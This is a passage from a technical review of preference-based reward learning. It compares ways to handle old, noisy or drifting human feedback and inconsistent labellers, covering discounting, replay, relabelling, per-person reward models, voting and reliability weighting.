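They trained a new reward model on the chosen data each round, then restarted the language model from its original weights and trained it for 6,000 steps. Keeping all the old judgements gave the highest gold scores. Its lead was already clear in the second round, and was largest when the language model had moved a moderate distance from its starting point (a KL divergence of 50 to 200 nats). Beyond about 200 nats, gold scores collapsed to below zero in the first round but stayed positive in the fourth with all three methods.

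The fixed-size sample did slightly better than the latest data alone. This is the fairest test of whether old comparisons are useful, because both options have the same number of comparisons, but the latest-data option had only four runs, compared with eight for the others. Anthropic also held the amount of data fixed, at about 44,000 comparisons per model, and found that a mixture of old and new data beat old data alone. So at a fixed size, a mixture seems at least as good as old or new data alone.

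Most of the advantage of keeping everything probably comes from having more data. Wolf and colleagues point to earlier evidence that more training data reduces overoptimisation. Because they trained every reward model for five passes over its data, the one with 4,000 comparisons also had four times as many updates as the others. Collecting 4,000 new comparisons in the last round would show how much the age of the data matters, but it would require four times as much labelling.

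Fresh comparisons delayed overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. The gains flattened after three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after four. In every round, the reward model's scores again diverged from the gold model's once the language model had moved far enough from its starting point.

### Merging models instead of data

Training on all the data takes more computation each round, so Wolf and colleagues also tried reusing the old reward models. They averaged the scores of the models from every round, took the lowest score, or averaged the models' weights. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores or weights did no better overall than using the latest model. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest did nearly as well as keeping all the data by the fourth round.

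The language model's starting weights in each round also mattered. Restarting from the original weights was the most reliable choice, though it discards any useful training from the previous round. When training continued from the previous round's weights instead, the language model overoptimised again in the second round and didn't recover. Its average gold score stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four, even though the reward model had newer data by then. Starting partway between the weights from the beginning and end of the previous round led to steady improvement on average, but the worst runs still didn't recover.

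The study can't settle whether to keep poor early labels, because the same gold model labelled every round, so the labels had no drift and no extra errors at the start. This matches the last column of the table above, where keeping all the labels is bound to work best. The experiment would be a much better test if the researchers flipped, say, 40% of the first round's labels and no others.

### The case for forgetting

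A system needs some new feedback when preferences change. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves this for an agent that chooses between two actions, where the right action switches at an unknown time. An agent that never uses feedback after acting can't detect the switch. If the switch is equally likely at any time, even the best fixed plan gets about a quarter of its choices wrong, so its errors grow with the number of rounds. An agent that updates after its first error makes only about one mistake per switch, provided the feedback reveals the right action. The proof doesn't show how quickly to forget old feedback.

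Discounting is the usual answer. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, let the rewards in the Bradley-Terry model change over time and aim to learn the current ones. They multiply the loss on each label by

γ^(T − t − 1)

where t is when the person gave the label and T is the present. The newest labels have a weight of 1, and at γ = 0.95 a label 50 steps older has a weight of 0.08. They write this loss for an ordinary reward model but mostly test it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Their version is called NS-DPO, for non-stationary DPO.

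One test of NS-DPO used 10,000 comparisons spread over 100 time steps. One reward model labelled the early comparisons and a different one labelled the later ones. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model was then tested on predicting the second reward model's choices. When the change came late and the two reward models disagreed on most pairs, NS-DPO was up to 20% more accurate than methods that weight all labels equally.

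If every preference reverses at step 81, 80% of the labels still favour the old answer, so a method that weights all labels equally learns the old preferences. At γ = 0.95, the labels from after the change have about 65% of the total weight, which is enough for the new preferences to prevail. NS-DPO and ordinary DPO did about equally well when preferences didn't change, and when the labelling models disagreed on no more than 70% of pairs.

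NS-DPO also did better when preferences changed gradually. Son and colleagues simulated a shift from the opinions of people in the United States to those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO predicted the final preferences with over 60% accuracy, compared with about 55% for methods that did not account for time. Writing the date into the prompt, so that the language model could learn the trend, made little difference.

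In a small artificial task, a sliding window with the best window length reached a final accuracy similar to NS-DPO's, though training took longer. Preferences in the task stayed fixed for 33 steps, changed over the next 33 and then stayed fixed again. Son and colleagues suggest that NS-DPO's discounting is faster because it still gets some information from the old comparisons.

### How fast should the weights fall?

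The right discount depends on how much preferences have changed, which a project usually doesn't know. Son and colleagues derive this value for a simplified model:

γ = 1 − √(B / (d · T))

B is the total change in preferences, d is the number of features that preferences depend on, and T is the number of time steps. If preferences don't change, γ is 1 and every label keeps its full weight. Quadrupling B doubles the rate of forgetting.

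Even with the best discount, drift increases the data needed to tighten the bound on lost reward. In this model, the bound shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. With fixed preferences, comparable methods need only four times as much.

In some experiments, Son and colleagues set γ using the known date of the change, so that labels from around that date had a weight of less than 1%. This makes the results look better than a real project could expect. But accuracy in the artificial task was about the same for any γ from 0.5 to 0.9, so an exact value may not be necessary.

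These tests are good evidence for discounting old labels when people's standards change, but weaker evidence for discounting labels that were careless to begin with, because the old labels in the tests were correct by the standard of the time and the new ones were no more reliable. In the example with 40% random errors, a 20% discount was worse than no discount.

### Forgetting only what has changed

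*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) describes a system designed to avoid forgetting preferences that are still valid. The system chooses which of several language models' responses to show a user, and it receives a rating only for that response. A small network predicts the ratings. The system also tracks how much evidence it has about each combination of features, and when it has little, it is more likely to try a response that may not be the best.

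Ordinary systems of this kind only become more confident as evidence accumulates. If a user who liked short answers starts to want long ones, the system may be too confident in short answers to try anything else. The agent that underrates action B and never tries it again has the same problem.

PEARL reverses some of that confidence when a prediction is surprisingly wrong. After each rating, it compares the error with a running average of that user's recent errors. If the error is larger, PEARL raises its uncertainty about responses with similar features and leaves the rest unchanged. A user can therefore change their mind about length without PEARL having to relearn their preferences about formality. The increase in uncertainty is proportional to the square of the error, and the total can never exceed its starting level.

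Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested this on ratings by 1,500 people of responses from 21 language models, with simulated changes in preference. With moderate drift, PEARL scored 4.0 points higher than always picking the response with the best predicted rating, and 3 to 10 points higher than sliding windows and uniform discounting. When preferences stayed the same, it did about as well as always picking the response with the best predicted rating. A model that never updated scored 48 points, while choosing at random scored 54.

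PEARL doesn't store pairs in a preference buffer, so its results may not carry over to PEBBLE. Its principle might still apply if a project could down-weight old labels only for behaviour where new labels keep contradicting them.

RIME treats surprising feedback as a probable mistake, while PEARL treats it as a sign that what it learned earlier may be out of date. The right response depends on whether the person was careless or changed their mind. One surprising label isn't enough to tell, but several in the same direction are better evidence of a change.

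### What a model loses without its old data

Old labels may also cover behaviour that new labels don't. Training only on new data can then make a network lose what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *CPPO*, measured this in a reward model for summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 human comparisons of summaries of posts about relationships, then on about 40,000 covering other topics. These are its accuracies on held-out human choices:

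| Training | Relationships | Other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Relationships only | 74.4% | – |
| Then other topics, without protection | 69.7% | 75.0% |
| Then other topics, with protected weights | 72.0% | 74.8% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the fall from 74.4% to 69.7% erased about a fifth of the model's advantage over guessing. The protection method, MAS, penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for the earlier data. It halved the drop and barely reduced performance on the new topics.

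The language models showed a similar pattern. A larger reward model, trained on all the comparisons, scored their summaries. The average score was 2.50 after training on the two sets of posts in order and 2.67 after retraining on both sets together. Scores varied between runs by about as much as this gap, but scores on the old topics also fell less with retraining on both sets, by 0.06 compared with 0.14.

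Zhang and colleagues designed CPPO for projects that can no longer use their old data, perhaps for privacy reasons. It gives each of the language model's responses two weights, one for learning and one for staying close to the previous model. Both weights are high for likely responses with high scores. If a likely response gets a low score, CPPO concentrates on changing it. It treats unlikely responses with low scores as noise and gives them little weight.

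CPPO scored 3.21, well above retraining on all the data. However, it already led by 3.18 to 2.63 after the first set of posts, when there was nothing to forget. Most of its advantage therefore seems to come from more stable training, so the result isn't good evidence that a project can do without its old comparisons.

### Replaying a little old data

As a compromise, *COPF* (Zhang, Gui and colleagues, 2023) stores 1% of the comparisons from each earlier task and mixes them into later training. It also records the probability that the ideal model for that task would write each stored response, and penalises the language model for moving away from those probabilities.

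To get these probabilities, they turn people's rankings into scores. With two responses, the better one scores 0.5 and the worse one −0.5. The target probability is then proportional to

(probability under the previous model) × exp(score / β)

where a smaller β puts more weight on people's preferences and less on the previous model. The method needs only the relative probabilities of the responses that people ranked, so it doesn't have to consider every possible response.

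The revised version, *COPR* (Zhang, Gui and colleagues, 2023), reports results for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model that learned three tasks in order: giving helpful and harmless answers, summarising posts, and writing positive film reviews. COPR's average score over the three tasks was 0.863, compared with 0.848 for DPO. Learning new tasks lowered DPO's scores on old ones by 0.026 on average but raised COPR's by 0.006. A variant of COPR that drew its scores from a bell curve lost 0.021 on old tasks, so the benefit depends on details of the method.

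DPO and the other methods in that comparison also replayed 1% of the old data, so the results don't show how much the replay helped or whether 10% would have been better.

COPR and CPPO both assume that old preferences are worth preserving. If a stored comparison is wrong, COPR's penalty holds the language model to the wrong answer. CPPO can similarly preserve behaviour that a faulty reward model scored highly. Neither method was tested with poor early labels, and the old and new data differed in subject rather than in quality.

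### What developers do

Companies mostly seem to keep their old data, as Anthropic and Meta did, apart from some of a new vendor's first batch.

This fits the calculations above. Companies' prompts are too varied for a new batch to cover them all, so old comparisons may be the only evidence on some subjects. Discarding the first batch also makes sense if the labellers were still learning the instructions, because the company then knows which labels are poor. But these accounts describe what the companies did without comparing it with discounting by age, and a company may keep everything just because it is convenient.

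### Asking people again

The choice between keeping, down-weighting and discarding old judgements depends on whether they are noisy, out of date or still sound. A project can find out by asking people to judge a sample of the old pairs again.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, did this on a large scale with moral choices. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and analysed the answers of 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six of these appeared twice in every session, and the researchers shuffled the order of the patients and their details so that people wouldn't recognise the repeats.

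People changed their answers to the same question 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. Keswani and colleagues tested whether people's standards had changed too by fitting a separate model to each person's answers in each session and comparing the models' predictions. The predictions agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart.

People's answers and standards didn't always change together. Of the 404 people, 55 gave relatively unstable answers while their fitted models stayed fairly stable, which looks more like noise than drift. Another 153 were relatively unstable in both. Models trained on each of these 153 people's answers made errors 16 percentage points more often than models for people who were stable in both. In three of the four sessions tested, errors for the 153 also increased with time since training.

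Keswani and colleagues suggest giving recent answers more weight if people have really changed their minds, and using methods that tolerate noise if the changes are random. They also warn that it isn't possible to tell from choices alone why someone's answers changed. Many people relied on fewer details in later sessions. They might have worked out what mattered to them, or they might have been tired, in which case the earlier answers are better.

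### Turning repeat answers into weights

For a preference buffer, a project could draw random pairs from each feedback round and have people judge them again without seeing the old labels. It should include pairs from the latest rounds, because people don't always agree with themselves even when nothing has changed. If errors are independent, the chance that an old label matches the new answer is

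A = ½ + ½ · (1 − 2η_old) · (1 − 2η_new)

In the example, people now make 10% errors, so they should agree with 82% of recent labels but only 58% of the early ones. If the recent labels and the repeat answers have the same error rate, the best weight for an early label, relative to a recent one, is

(2·A_early − 1) / (2·A_recent − 1) = 0.16 / 0.64 = 0.25

This matches the ideal weight from the first comparison. The project can calculate it without the true answers, but needs enough repeat answers. With 100 early pairs, the margin of error on the weight is about 0.3, which is precise enough to show that the early labels deserve less than full weight but not how much less. With 400 pairs, it is about 0.15. If people make the same mistake each time they see a difficult pair, the old labels will look more accurate than they are.

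The overall agreement rate isn't enough, because drift can look like carelessness. If a person's standard has reversed on half the pairs, they will agree with about 82% of old labels on the unaffected pairs and 18% on the others. That averages 50%, the same as for random labels. The project should therefore look at each kind of behaviour separately, and at the direction of the changes:

| What the repeat answers show | Likely reason | What to do with the old labels |
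|---|---|---|
| Early labels match as often as recent ones | No change | Keep them all |
| Early labels match less often, with no clear pattern | More random error | Reduce their weight, or drop them if agreement is near 50% |
| Changes favour one kind of behaviour | Drift or systematic error | Relabel or drop those labels and keep the rest |

In the last case, asking people why they changed their answers can help separate drift from an earlier oversight. Either way, the old labels no longer represent what those people want, unless the new answers are careless.

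The repeat answers can also replace the labels they check. In the 1,500-label example, relabelling 100 of the early pairs raises the buffer's value from 540 effective labels to 614, while labelling 100 new pairs raises it to 600. New pairs also show the agent's current behaviour, so this small difference isn't a reason to relabel everything. But it does mean that a project with many poor early labels loses little or nothing by running the check.

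## How can judgements from inconsistent people be combined?

Asking people to judge old clips again only works while those people are available. Pref-GUIDE is for projects that have only the ratings they already collected. Ji and Chen built it using ratings of game-playing agents from 50 people, who often contradicted themselves and each other. It handles self-contradiction by comparing only ratings made within a few seconds of each other. For disagreements between people, it trains a separate reward model for each person and has the models vote.

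### Where the ratings come from

Zhang and colleagues collected the ratings for GUIDE. They paid each person $20 and asked them only to assess how well the agent was doing. In Bowling, the agent rolls ten times and scores a point for each pin. In Find Treasure, it has 15 seconds to reach a treasure in a maze it can only partly see. In Hide and Seek, it chases an opponent through a maze. Pref-GUIDE uses five minutes of each person's ratings from Bowling and ten minutes from each of the other games.

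Everyone also took six short cognitive tests, such as reacting to a colour change and rotating shapes in their head. People with higher scores tended to train better agents. Those with quick reflexes tended to get better results in Hide and Seek in particular, probably because a late rating in a fast game is applied to the wrong moment.

Zhang and colleagues shifted every rating back to allow for reaction time, by two seconds in Bowling and one second in the mazes. They chose these delays by trying the games themselves and used the same delays for everyone. Ji and Chen's clips each consist of three images and the agent's actions, with a new clip about every half second. If someone reacts half a second more slowly than the correction assumes, their rating ends up on a neighbouring clip.

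### Drift, noise or missing context?

As further evidence that people are inconsistent, Ji and Chen made the plot described earlier for all 50 people, not just one participant. They used an image network to place similar clips close together, and for most people found no clear link between a clip's position and its rating. For one person, they also picked eight clips per game and looked for each clip's nearest match at least 100 time steps away. The matches looked very similar or nearly identical, but their ratings were very different.

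This shows that a reward model can't predict the ratings well from these clips. But like the first plot, it can't separate drift from carelessness, and there are other possible explanations. The person may have reacted late. The image network may also treat two clips as alike when they differ in a small detail that matters, such as whether the treasure is in view. And a clip of about a second leaves out earlier events that can affect how people rate it.

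MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, directly tested how a learner's earlier behaviour affects people's ratings. Online workers trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without stepping on green cells, and rated each step from −50 to 50. The dog followed a script in which it behaved badly, acceptably or well for two episodes, depending on the group, and then took the same acceptable detour in the third. The first step of that detour got an average rating of 9.8 from people who had seen a bad dog, −18.3 from those who had seen an acceptable one and −10.8 from those who had seen a good one.

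All three groups had the same goal but apparently rated the step by whether it was an improvement. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore suggest treating a rating as an advantage, meaning how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour. On this view, praise for a good action should fade as the agent adopts it, even if the person's standard never changes. If a reward model's only input is the clip, this fading would look like drift. But the experiment compared different groups, so it can't show how much one person's ratings change during a session.

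A better test for drift would take many pairs of near-identical clips and check whether the differences in rating grow with the time between the clips. If people are just careless, the differences should be about as large after five seconds as after five minutes. Ji and Chen's close-up examples only include clips that are far apart in time, so they lack the closely spaced pairs needed for this comparison. Ji (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE Dataset*, released 31 GB of the project's files, which may allow others to run this test.

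### Comparing ratings a few seconds apart

Pref-GUIDE moves a window of ten consecutive clips, or about five seconds, along each person's record. It compares the ratings in all 45 pairs of clips in the window and labels the higher-rated clip in each pair as better. If the two ratings differ by less than 5% of the range (0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1), it records a tie. It then trains a reward model for each person on that person's pairs, using the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

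Suppose someone always rates heading for the treasure 0.3 higher than wandering, but becomes stricter over ten minutes and ends up marking everything 0.5 lower. The agent also improves, so 90% of the wandering clips come early and 90% of the treasure-seeking clips come late:

| Behaviour | Early rating | Late rating | Average of all its ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wandering | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.25 |
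| Heading for the treasure | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.15 |

GUIDE's regression learns values close to the averages, so it gives wandering a higher reward than heading for the treasure. But in any window that contains both behaviours, heading for the treasure scores 0.3 higher. The person's standard changes by less than 0.004 within a window, which is far too little to affect a comparison.

However, Pref-GUIDE never compares early clips with late ones directly. If the agent only wandered at the start and only headed for the treasure at the end, no window would contain both behaviours. The method also can't distinguish a person who becomes more generous from an agent that slowly gets better, since both raise the ratings gradually. Steady progress of 0.5 over ten minutes would produce only ties within each window. These ties train the reward model to score neighbouring clips equally, which could make it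 underrate the progress.

The windows also don't help if the person's preferences reverse. If someone prefers wandering to standing still at first but later prefers the opposite, both sets of labels stay in the data. Discounting labels by age is better suited to that kind of change.

Overlapping windows produce a lot of training data from few ratings. A typical clip has 18 neighbours close enough for comparison, and the algorithm enters those 18 pairs 90 times in total. If someone accidentally rates a clip far too low, up to 90 labels are wrong. A pooled error rate that treated these as independent mistakes would be misleading.

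### How the reward models vote

In the voting version, all 50 reward models score each pair of clips, including pairs from games that other people rated. A model's vote is 1 if it scores clip A higher, 0 if it scores clip B higher and 0.5 if the scores are almost equal. The average vote becomes the new label. If 35 models vote 1, five vote 0.5 and ten vote 0, the label is 0.75. A final reward model trains on these labels.

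Each person rates a separate set of clips. The votes come from networks, each trained on one person's ratings, so a network can misjudge unfamiliar behaviour that the person would have judged correctly.

Voting works well when the voters make different mistakes. If each of 50 models is right 60% of the time, independently of the others, their majority vote is right about 92% of the time. But if each has a 60% chance of being wrong about some kind of behaviour, the majority is wrong about that behaviour about 92% of the time. Voting therefore reduces the effect of random error and personal quirks but strengthens mistakes that most people share.

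### Pref-GUIDE's results

After the people left, Ji and Chen continued training the agents for 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 minutes in each maze. They averaged each result over five runs and showed the scores only as learning curves. They reported results separately for the 15 people with the highest cognitive scores and for all 50.

With the top 15 people, the individual version, which uses one person's reward model without voting, clearly beat GUIDE in all three games. With all 50, it fell slightly below GUIDE in Find Treasure, which Ji and Chen attribute to low-quality feedback. The windows may make a method more sensitive to such feedback because they remove slow changes in the ratings and leave the moment-to-moment ones, which depend most on attention and timing.

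Voting did best with both groups. In the two mazes, agents trained with voting beat agents trained on a reward that experts had designed from the distance to the target and the area explored. With voting, more of the 50 people also trained agents that reached a given score.

Voting performed about as well with all 50 people as with the top 15. Ji and Chen take this as evidence that voting dilutes poor feedback. But in the method they describe, all 50 models vote. If that was also true in the top-15 test, the two groups' agents learned from similar labels, and similar scores would be expected.

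The 15 people with the lowest cognitive scores supplied 29% to 30% of the winning votes in each game, almost exactly their share of the voters. This suggests their models weren't much noisier than the rest. If they had voted at random while the others sided with the majority 70% of the time, they would have supplied only about 23%. So voting probably helps mostly by averaging out errors that everyone makes, rather than by outvoting this group.

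### Windows, ties and pooled data

Ji and Chen also tested the method on the top 15 without the windows and without the tie rule, and each removal noticeably reduced performance. The result for the windows is some of their best evidence that carelessness alone doesn't explain the inconsistency, since careless ratings should be equally unreliable however far apart in time they are. It is consistent with drift, but also with ratings that depend on the agent's recent behaviour, which changes little in five seconds. They didn't test a simpler correction that would also remove a slow shift, such as subtracting each person's recent average from their ratings.

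Comparing voting with the individual version isn't quite fair, because voting uses 50 people's ratings instead of one person's. In the mazes, that is over eight hours of feedback per game instead of ten minutes. Pooling is a fairer comparison, since it trains one reward model on everybody's data. It did better than voting in Bowling but worse in the two mazes. Replacing the average vote with a simple win or loss for the majority also did worse.

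Ji and Chen suggest that pooled data contained conflicting labels on similar clips. That can't be the whole explanation, because a Bradley-Terry model trained on conflicting labels learns the share of people who prefer each clip, which the average vote also measures. But in pooled data each pair has a label from only one person, while voting gives it 50 opinions. Each person's model has also smoothed out some of that person's random errors before the vote. In Bowling, each person gave only half as much feedback, so the individual models may have been too poor for voting to work well, and people's ratings also seemed more consistent.

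### Estimating who is reliable

Pref-GUIDE gives each person's model one vote, however careless that person was. Other methods give reliable people more weight. These methods can estimate who is reliable without a set of right answers, because accurate people agree with each other more often than careless people do.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal err independently on 10%, 20% and 40% of pairs. By the formula used earlier for repeat answers, Ann and Ben agree on 74% of pairs, Ann and Cal on 58%, and Ben and Cal on 56%. Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting one gives 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Each result is the product of two people's signals, where a person with error rate η has signal 1 − 2η. Ann's signal must then be √(0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12) = 0.8, so her error rate is 10%.

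Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024) use a version of this idea for larger groups in *Crowd-PrefRL*. They simulated 300 crowds of 7, 11 or 15 people, with error rates mostly between 15% and 40%. Weighted votes were more accurate than simple majorities in about 90% of the crowds, usually by up to four percentage points. The gain was largest in crowds whose members differed most in reliability. In a crowd with a gain of about four points, weighted voting also led to better agents on three walking and running tasks.

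The method requires everyone to label every pair, so 15 people provide one well-checked label in the time they could have labelled 15 different pairs. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, avoid this requirement by estimating people's reliability and the rewards together. They use the formula behind B-Pref's stochastic teacher, but estimate a separate rationality constant β for each person, between −1 and 1, as a measure of reliability. With a reward gap of 2, someone with a β of 0.5 picks the better item 73% of the time. Someone with a β of −1 consistently prefers the worse item, and picks the better one only 12% of the time. The program alternates between using the current rewards to estimate each person's reliability and using those estimates to improve the rewards. Shejole and colleagues report that this outperformed earlier methods, especially when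 many workers were answering at random.

However, two-way choices provide little information about reliability. *REALM*, a method for language models, also learns one reliability score per annotator without being given the right answers. *REALM* (2026) reports that the method ranked simulated annotators correctly in all 15 tests. For a reliable annotator, whose true score was 0.9, it estimated between 0.81 and 0.99 on four datasets with several possible answers, but only 0.28 on a dataset with two. Preference labels are also two-way choices, so a project might rank its labellers correctly but give them the wrong weights.

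### Reversing a contrary person's labels

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) adds a similar trust score to PEBBLE. When a person's score is negative, the reward model learns the opposite of their labels. The experiments simulated four people who each labelled different pairs, one of whom always favoured the worse clip. In a task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, the agent trained with this method succeeded about 85% of the time. RIME, which filters single labels without regard to who gave them, succeeded about half as often, and PEBBLE almost never succeeded. The differences were smaller when the unreliable person answered at random instead.

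A consistently contrary person can be more useful than a random one. On Walker with 500 comparisons and two reliable people out of five, the return was 263 when the other three answered at random and 533 when one of those three was contrary instead. Few real people are likely to be wrong so consistently, though. In a separate simulation, a person who was contrary only some of the time got a trust score near zero or slightly above it.

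Labels alone can't establish which side is right, because reversing every reward and every trust score leaves all the predictions unchanged. The program could therefore learn the opposite of the correct reward. To prevent this, Hosseini and colleagues start with all rewards at zero and equal trust in everyone, so that the majority determines the direction. The program chose correctly in all 200 runs with three reliable people and one contrary person, but never with one reliable person and three contrary ones. They call this "a majority rule rather than a correctness guarantee".

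A single score per person also hides differences in what people are good at. *The Expertise Problem* (2022) therefore lets a teacher's reliability depend on the behaviour they are judging. Reliability can also change over time. Someone who gets 40% of labels wrong in the first rounds and 10% later would get one score in between, which gives their early labels too much weight and their later ones too little. Scoring a person's early and late rounds separately would address this, but it leaves fewer labels for estimating each score.

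### Several reward models in one

In *PrefMoE*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to accommodate different standards within one reward model. The model contains four smaller networks, called experts, that each score a clip. A fifth network, the router, uses the clip to set how much each expert counts towards the final reward. The aim is for one expert to learn about stability, for example, and another about speed.

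With 2,000 comparisons from 100 crowdworkers, PrefMoE averaged 84.3 across six walking and running tasks, compared with 77.4 for the same model with only one expert. When a further 30% of labels were randomly flipped, PrefMoE kept 88% of its score, while the single-expert version kept 74%. On five robot-arm tasks, where people had less to disagree about, the averages were close, at 74.6% and 73.4%.

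Extra experts also make a network larger, which could explain some of the gain. But the gain almost disappeared when Yuan and colleagues took the same number of labels from only ten people, so it does seem related to the variety of people. However, the walking and running tests use D4RL recordings, which can hide a poor reward.

PrefMoE handles disagreement less directly than its design suggests, because its router receives the clip but not the identity of the person who judged it. If one person prefers A and another prefers B, the model makes the same prediction for both people. Although it can learn to apply different standards to different kinds of behaviour, it can't learn that two people want different things from the same behaviour.

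### When people want different things

All these methods produce a single reward, which assumes that disagreement is mostly error. People may instead disagree because they have different values, and then a vote ignores the minority. Suppose 35 of 50 people want a delivery robot to be fast and 15 want it to keep well away from pedestrians. Averaging their votes gives speed a label of 0.7, and the reward model learns a reward gap of 0.85 in favour of speed. The label records the disagreement, but an agent that maximises this reward will choose speed every time.

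Estimating each person's reliability can make the result even worse for the 15. Because they consistently disagree with the majority, the program may rate them as unreliable. A method that allows negative trust scores could reverse their labels and count their concern for pedestrians as further evidence in favour of speed.

When everyone shares a goal, a vote that helps the agent reach it overrides nobody's values. A shared goal is a reasonable assumption for Pref-GUIDE's games. In Find Treasure, for example, people presumably all wanted the agent to find the treasure. But Ji and Chen judge their agents by game scores, which couldn't reveal the loss of a minority's preferences in a task where people want different things.

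Chhan and colleagues take a more general approach, looking for groups of people who agree before combining their labels. This can distinguish a minority with a shared view from careless people, because the minority agree among themselves while careless people disagree with everyone, including each other. In a test with a simulated hopping robot, 110 people judged it by forward speed and 40 by the height of its jumps. The program found both groups from their labels alone, then combined the labels within each group. About 1% of the minority's combined labels were wrong, and none of the majority's were.

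Later in training, the program could no longer find the groups, because the robot had learned to do both things well and the two groups now preferred the same clips. A single reward disadvantages neither group in that case. But anyone who checks for groups only at that stage could miss a conflict that returns when the agent's behaviour changes.

Finding the groups still leaves open what the agent should do. It could learn a separate policy for each group, which suits a personal assistant better than a robot on a public street. MaxMin-RLHF is designed to make the least satisfied person as satisfied as possible. Chhan and colleagues object that such methods fix the balance in advance, and suggest letting people set how much each group's reward counts. Setting those weights still means deciding whose wishes matter, which more accurate labels can't settle.

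Many projects couldn't use any of these methods on their existing data. Chhan and colleagues point out that public preference datasets usually leave out who gave each label. Without at least an anonymous identifier for each labeller, a developer can't train a reward model for each person, estimate anyone's reliability, or tell a consistent minority from scattered mistakes.
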